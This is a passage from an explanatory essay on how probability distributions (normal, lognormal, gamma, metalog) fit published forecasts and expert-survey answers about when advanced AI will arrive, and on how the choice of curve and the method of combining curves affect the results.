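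They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those futures, the median date for AI that can replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. If the forecast had been a sum of many small independent contributions, a single measurement could not have moved it so far.

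### Errors in the same direction

We can test for common causes more directly by checking past forecasts against outcomes. If the errors on separate questions were independent, and forecasters had no general bias, some forecasts would be too high and others too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred.

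| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
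| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd identifies a common cause in the uncertainty, in early 2025, about whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued. That single uncertainty shifted his answers about mathematics and programming in the same direction. It also affects arrival dates, because the models use trends in time horizons and revenue as inputs.

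The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest. Five independent errors would all fall on the same side about one time in 16 by chance, and Todd didn't choose the questions at random. The questions also overlap, since a better AI model tends to raise both test scores and revenue. The 18 months of fast progress are only one observation of the common cause, so they show that errors can be shared, but not how strongly errors would be correlated over twenty years.

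Some forecasts overestimated progress, and others were accurate. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 might prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by this point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

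Attention-grabbing claims and answers to a forecasting panel can be wrong in opposite directions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions, and four of those had failed because they predicted too much too soon, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Shared unknowns tend to make one person's errors on related questions move together, even if different people make different mistakes.

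### The shape of published timelines

Together, these factors give the published forecasts much longer upper tails than lower ones. The figures for Davidson's later model come from *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from simulations that draw the model's inputs at random according to his beliefs.

| Forecast | Ability | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's semi-informative prior, from Epoch AI | AGI | 2044 | after 2100 | after 2100 |
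| Davidson's later model, from *Monte Carlo analysis* | AGI | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Time-horizon method, updated May 2025, from Lifland and Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2026 | 2029 | 2052 |
| Gaps method, updated May 2025, from Lifland and Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2026 | 2030 | 2095 |
| Lifland's overall view, December 2025, from AI Futures Project | Automated coder | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |

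No normal distribution closely fits the gaps forecast, whose median is 4 years after its 10th percentile and 65 years before its 90th. A normal that matched the 10th percentile and the median would put the chance of arrival after 2050 at less than one in a billion. One that matched the median and the 90th percentile would put the 10th percentile in 1965.

These long tails partly reflect the forecasters' choice of inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic used lognormal distributions for most inputs and chose many of the ranges by intuition. They used a normal distribution for the highest achievable score on RE-Bench, but that is a test score rather than a length of time, and they found it made little difference to the forecast.

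Lifland also uses his own judgement to adjust the model's results. In December 2025, his version of the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved them to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of data could slow progress. Like unnoticed errors in laboratory measurements, these factors are left out of the calculation.

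Most of the project's forecasts also deliberately exclude some shared unknowns. The two models in the *AI 2027* forecast excluded catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns and major supply disruptions. Since August 2026, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. This is a sensible way to separate technical questions from political ones, but a reader who wants to estimate the actual arrival date has to account for politics too. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a ten-year international pause, for example, her distribution may need a second peak.

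### The best case for a normal timeline

A normal distribution is most plausible when little remains to be discovered. Suppose a company has finished training a model and must run 200 routine tests, one after another, before it can confirm that the model has some ability. The test durations are independent and exponentially distributed, with a mean of a tenth of a day. The total duration has a mean of 20 days, a standard deviation of 1.4 days and a skewness of 0.14, so a normal distribution would describe it well.

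Even this forecast depends on nothing unusual happening. Like the closure of the neighbouring hospital, a 5% chance of the tests revealing a fault that takes 60 days to fix would dominate the total, accounting for about 99% of its variance. The company could use a normal distribution for the tests but would need to treat the fault separately.

The other good candidate for a normal distribution is the date when a steady trend reaches a nearby threshold. If the forecaster's distribution for the growth rate is lognormal with a standard deviation of about 10%, the wait has a skewness of only 0.3. If her 80% range for the rate runs from half her median to twice it, the skewness is 1.9. Short forecasts are safer because the trend has less time to change, although the revisions of November 2026 show that it can change within three months.

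A normal distribution also implies, oddly, that the longer a forecaster waits without the ability arriving, the less additional time she should expect to wait. Suppose her belief is centred ten years from now with a standard deviation of four years. If 18 years pass without the ability, she should then expect it within about another year and a half. A real forecaster would more likely conclude that she had misunderstood the problem. Under Davidson's semi-informative prior with calendar-year trials, by contrast, each year without the ability adds a year to the median remaining wait.

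Many of these objections disappear if the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed, so that the wait itself is lognormal. This rules out dates in the past and allows a long upper tail. It is also plausible, because a forecaster might estimate the wait by multiplying the amount of research still needed by its difficulty, then dividing by the number of researchers, their productivity and the speed-up from AI. If she were independently unsure of each of these five factors, with an 80% range from half her median to twice it, and her median wait were 10 years, her 80% range for the wait would be about 2 to 47 years.

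However, five factors are few, and they aren't really independent, since investment affects several of them. The published forecast from Davidson's later model offers a rough check on the shape of the resulting distribution. Measured from 2022, the median wait for AGI is 3.0 times the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile is at least 3.7 times the median. The two ratios would be equal in a lognormal distribution, so a lognormal is a fair approximation except in the upper tail.

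A lognormal fits Lifland's December 2025 forecast less well. His 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years away, so the ratios between successive percentiles were 4.3 and 9.1. A lognormal that matches the first two percentiles puts the 90th in 2054 instead of 2085, and gives a 2.7% chance of arrival after 2085, where he gave 10%.

A mixture of two lognormals can match all three of Lifland's percentiles. In one such mixture, there is a 75% chance that current methods are good enough, in which case the median wait is 4.4 years and the 80% range is about 1.3 to 15 years. If they aren't, the median is 45 years and the 80% range is about 12 to 160 years. Lifland did not describe his belief this way, and other mixtures would fit equally well. Before using this one, an analyst would have to ask him whether the long tail comes from doubts about current methods, as the hospital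 analyst had to ask about flu.

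## What happens when curves are fitted to survey answers on AI timing

An analyst who is unsure which curve fits one person's forecast can ask that person about it, but can't do so with a survey of thousands that collects only three numbers from each. The longest-running such survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Its data show how much the choice of curve matters.

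### The survey and its gamma curves

The survey goes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, in which every question about dates came in two versions. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and said how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half received periods of 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years, and gave the probability of the milestone within each.

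The survey also described human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were forecasting what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, by least squares on the probabilities, and then averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. The 50% point for tasks also depended on the version of the question. It was 17 years away among people given fixed probabilities and 34 years away among those given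 fixed years.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". A more recent group of forecasters, most with some experience in AI but few with more than five years, answered a question with the same definition of machines doing every task. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of them expected this by 2030 and 90% by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-based models in the 2030s. By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive the following year, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The 2023 answers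 are still useful for studying curves because the raw data are public and other researchers have reanalysed them.

### Fitting 5, 20 and 50 years

Among respondents who received fixed probabilities, the median answers for machines doing every task were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The gap above the middle answer is twice the gap below it, so no normal distribution matches all three.

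A normal distribution that matches the 10th percentile of 5 years and the median of 20 years has a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 15 / 1.2816, or 11.7 years. Its 90th percentile is 35 years instead of 50. The chance that the wait will exceed 50 years is about 1 in 190 under this distribution, but 1 in 10 according to the survey answers. The distribution also puts 4% of its probability before the survey date, when the researchers knew the machines did not exist.

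Matching the 20 and the 50 instead makes this problem much worse. The standard deviation doubles to 23.4 years, and 20% of the probability is in the past. An analyst could delete that part and scale up the rest to total 100%, but the curve's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would then be about 6, 26 and 53 years, which no longer match the answers it was fitted to.

A lognormal distribution has equal ratios between its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, whereas a normal distribution has equal gaps. The increase from 5 to 20 years is fourfold, so a lognormal that matches those two answers has its 90th percentile at 80 years. One that matches the 20-year and 50-year answers has its 10th percentile at 8 years. The median answers are therefore too skewed for a normal distribution but not skewed enough for a lognormal.

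The gamma distribution happens to suit them very well. Its density is proportional to

$$x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta},$$

where $k$ sets the shape and $\theta$ the scale. With $k = 1.5$ and $\theta = 16.9$ years, the three percentiles are 4.9, 20 and 53 years. This is a good fit, but it doesn't reveal anything about how AI will develop. When a gamma describes a total of exponential stages, its shape is the number of stages, and nobody has proposed that human-level AI requires one and a half breakthroughs.

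### Answers that a normal fits exactly

For the question about occupations, by contrast, the median answers were evenly spaced at 40, 70 and 100 years, so a normal with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 23.4 years fits them exactly. It puts only about 1/700 of its probability in the past. A gamma or a lognormal that matches the 40 and the 70 overshoots the 100, with a 90th percentile of 112 years for the gamma and 122 for the lognormal.

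Nothing in the survey supports taking this as a sign that researchers think of automation as a sum, with each occupation in turn adding its own small delay. The survey defines full automation as the point when machines can do the last occupation, so its date is the maximum of the dates for individual occupations. It also prompted respondents to think about it this way by first asking them to name an occupation they expected to be among the last.

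The earlier data also fit this interpretation poorly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers about full automation of 50, 100 and 200 years in the 2016 round. Each answer is double the one before, so a lognormal fits them exactly, while a normal that matched the first two would have its 90th percentile at 150 years. It is hard to believe that researchers thought of automation as a product in 2016 and as a sum in 2023. All six numbers from the two rounds are round, which may be the main reason the curves fit so neatly.

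Another problem is that both sets of numbers, like the 5, 20 and 50, are medians across people, taken separately for each question, and perhaps no single respondent gave all three numbers in a set. Suppose three researchers answer as follows.

| Researcher | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 years | 20 years | 90 years |
| B | 40 years | 70 years | 150 years |
| C | 60 years | 75 years | 100 years |
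| Median of the column | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years |

Each of these researchers' distributions has a longer tail on the right, so a normal distribution fits none of them. Their medians are nevertheless distributed perfectly symmetrically. To learn the shape of experts' beliefs, an analyst must look at each respondent separately.

### What Adamczewski found

In his 2024 report, Adamczewski ranked gamma distributions fitted to survey answers on AI timing from best to worst and plotted a selection from the poorer half. The fit in the middle of the ranking was acceptable, but in the worst 15%, the curve clearly contradicted at least one of the respondent's answers. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted gamma put the chance at 99.98%, which raised the odds from 9 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1.

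When a gamma couldn't match all three answers, it tended to match two closely and fit the third badly, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% answer. The same thing happened to the 160 in the hospital example. Least squares on probabilities gives an error of 5 percentage points the same weight everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much larger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%.

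Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss instead. With $p_i$ for the respondent's probability and $F(x_i)$ for the curve's, as before, this is

$$-\sum_i \Bigl[p_i\log F(x_i) + (1-p_i)\log\bigl(1-F(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The log loss is smallest when the curve's probability matches the respondent's, and it grows without limit as the curve approaches certainty about something the respondent doubted. If the respondent says 90%, least squares penalises curves that give 80% and 99.98% almost equally, since each is about 10 points out. The log loss, measured from its minimum, is about 14 times as large for 99.98% as for 80%. Refitting the gammas with the log loss removed the extreme errors, but it could not make them match all three answers because a gamma has only two adjustable parameters.

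Adamczewski then replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass exactly through every answer, and the combined forecast hardly changed. Changing the loss function or using other standard families, such as the Weibull, also made little difference. He developed the exact-fitting curves himself and they are proprietary, so he had no obvious reason to play down their importance.

He admits he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. One likely reason is that most of the gamma fits were acceptable. Another is that the respondents disagreed so much. Among people given fixed probabilities, the middle 70% of answers for when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task ran from 7 to 50 years. A few percentage points of error in one person's curve make little difference to a spread that wide. The result may not extend to the normal distribution. The standard families he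 names can be skewed and start at zero, whereas for many respondents, a normal would put some probability in the past.

### Combining the curves matters more

The method of combining the curves had a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 2%, 5% and 80% for an early date. The mean is 29% and the median is 5%. For a much later date they give 30%, 90% and 99%, so the mean is 73% and the median is 90%. At both dates, the mean gives more weight to the one person who disagrees with the others. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted, with the median probability starting below the mean and eventually rising above it.

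Averaging years instead of probabilities isn't practical, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer for a 90% chance of machines doing every task to about 457,000 years. Some statisticians recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. For forecasts of 1% and 10% this produces 3.2%, and for 0.1% and 10% it produces 1.0%, while the ordinary mean is about 5% in both cases. But a single answer of 0% or 100% would determine the result, and many respondents gave one of those answers.

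The table shows Adamczewski's recalculation of the original results and his preferred version, which weights the questions about tasks and occupations equally.

| Question | Curve for each person | Method of combining | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
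| Both | Exact fit | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Much of the difference between the first and last rows comes from including the occupations question. Adamczewski is confident that exact-fitting curves are an improvement, but they change the headline result little. Using the median instead of the mean changes it a lot, and he has very low confidence that the median is better.

Combining people's answers also undermines the case for a normal distribution. Even if every respondent's belief were normal, the mean of their curves would be a mixture of normals. If half of them centred theirs on 20 years and half on 70, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, the combined curve would have two humps. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real data. For some years late this century, one large group of respondents gave the automation of all occupations a probability near zero, and another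 gave it a probability near one. The combined curve mainly reflects disagreement between experts, so an argument about how one expert's uncertainty adds up can't justify its shape.

### Curves that pass through every answer

Analysts who want an exact fit have public alternatives to Adamczewski's curves. He says he knows of no standard family with three adjustable numbers that can match any three answers, but the Myerson distribution, which fitted the flu forecast of 80, 100 and 160, can do so when the outer percentiles are equally far from 50%, as the 10th and 90th are. Fitted directly to the answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, it puts about 2% of its probability in the past. Fitting it to their logarithms avoids past dates but rules out any wait of more than about 300 years.

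Metalog distributions, which the decision analyst Tom Keelin introduced in 2016, are more adaptable. Most families start from a formula for the probability of each value. A metalog starts from a formula for the percentiles. If $Q(p)$ is the value that the quantity has probability $p$ of falling below, the version with three terms is

$$Q(p) = a_1 + a_2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + a_3\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

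The number $a_1$ is the median, $a_2$ sets the width of the curve and $a_3$ sets how lopsided it is. When $a_3$ is zero, the curve is a logistic distribution. The formula is linear in the three numbers, so an analyst can find them from three percentiles with school algebra and no trial and error. For percentiles of 5, 20 and 50 years, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are 20, 10.2 and 8.5. If an expert gives more than three percentiles, the analyst can fit a metalog with more terms.

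This metalog matches all three answers exactly but still puts 4% of its probability in the past, just like the normal that matched the 5 and the 20. The usual remedy is to apply the formula to the logarithm of the wait, which makes $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ equal to 3.00, 0.524 and −0.267. The curve then starts at zero and still passes through all three answers. Metalogs can also be only so lopsided. With three terms fitted to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the larger of the two gaps between neighbouring percentiles can be at most about five times the smaller one. Beyond that, the formula would make some higher percentiles smaller than lower ones, which is impossible.

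An exact match may not be worth having when people's percentiles are as rough as the Heathrow taxi exercise suggests, because a curve that reproduces every answer also reproduces the careless ones. For most respondents, a gamma distribution that misses by two or three percentage points is probably as faithful to their beliefs as an exact fit. But rounding can't explain the gap between 90% and 99.98%. An analyst could use a simple family for the respondents it fits closely and an exact-fitting curve for the rest.

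### When the family still matters

The choice of distribution family has a small effect on the combined forecast but can have a larger effect on other uses of the curves. It matters most when an analyst has to extrapolate far beyond the answers. This often happened with the fixed-years version of the occupations question, where the median respondent gave 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Those answers cover only the first tenth of the probability, so the rest has to come from the fitted curve.

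A normal distribution that matches the respondent's 2% and 10% answers reaches 50% after 100 years. A gamma distribution with a shape of 2 also matches both answers but reaches 50% after 158 years, and a lognormal reaches it after 229 years. All three curves give a chance of 1% or less within the first 10 years, which the respondent could easily have rounded to 0%. A reported median of 2123 or 2252 for this person would therefore mostly reflect the analyst's choice of distribution family.

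The tails of the fitted curves differ even when the answers cover most of the range. The next table compares five curves fitted to the medians of 5, 20 and 50 years, treated here as one person's answers for illustration. The first column of figures leaves out any probability that a curve assigns to the past.

| Curve | Chance of arrival in the first year | Chance of a wait over 100 years | Median further wait if nothing has happened by year 45 |
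|---|---|---|---|
| Normal through 5 and 20 | 0.9% | 4 in a trillion | 3 years |
| Normal through 20 and 50 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 9 years |
| Gamma with shape 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 13 years |
| Metalog through all three, starting at zero | 1.0% | 1.7% | 14 years |
| Lognormal through 5 and 20 | 0.3% | 7% | 29 years |

The gamma and the metalog agree fairly well, except that the metalog makes a wait of more than a century twice as likely. For a government deciding whether to prepare for AI arriving within a year, the lognormal gives a probability about a quarter of that from most of the other curves. The normal curve through 5 and 20 years is useless for a pension fund that plans a century ahead, because it makes a wait of over 100 years practically impossible, even though the respondent gave a 10% chance to a wait of more than 50 years.

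The last column shows what each curve implies for someone who keeps using it while the machines fail to arrive. She updates by removing the past years and scaling up the remaining probability. The normal curve through 5 and 20 gives only a 1.6% chance that she will still be waiting at year 45. If she is, the curve implies an average wait of about four more years, with a nearly one in five chance that the machines arrive within the next year.

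If the machines haven't arrived after 45 years, the gamma gives them a 5% chance of arriving in the next year. The expected further wait under the gamma starts at 25 years and falls over time, but it never drops below 17, because the tail of a gamma becomes nearly exponential. Under the lognormal, the chance for the next year is less than 3%, and the expected further wait has grown from 36 years to 55. These three people could have agreed in 2023 that the machines had even odds of arriving within 20 years, and two of them could also have agreed exactly on the 5-year figure, but by this point they would have very different views on whether to expect the machines soon.

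Which of these is right depends on whether the remaining work is routine or of unknown difficulty. An extra survey question could distinguish these cases better than any choice of distribution family, by asking respondents what they would expect if the milestone had still not arrived by, say, their own 90% date. An answer of "any day now" would favour a thin tail, and "perhaps another fifty years" would favour a heavy one.

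Researchers also change their forecasts in response to events. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The wait for such machines can't explain this, because it rules out only the earliest dates and so can only move a median later, whatever the curve. ChatGPT launched during those 14 months, and the similar group of researchers who answered in 2023 had presumably taken account of it. A curve fitted to someone's answers can be used to work out how their forecast should change as time passes without such machines, but finding out how they respond to other news requires asking them again.
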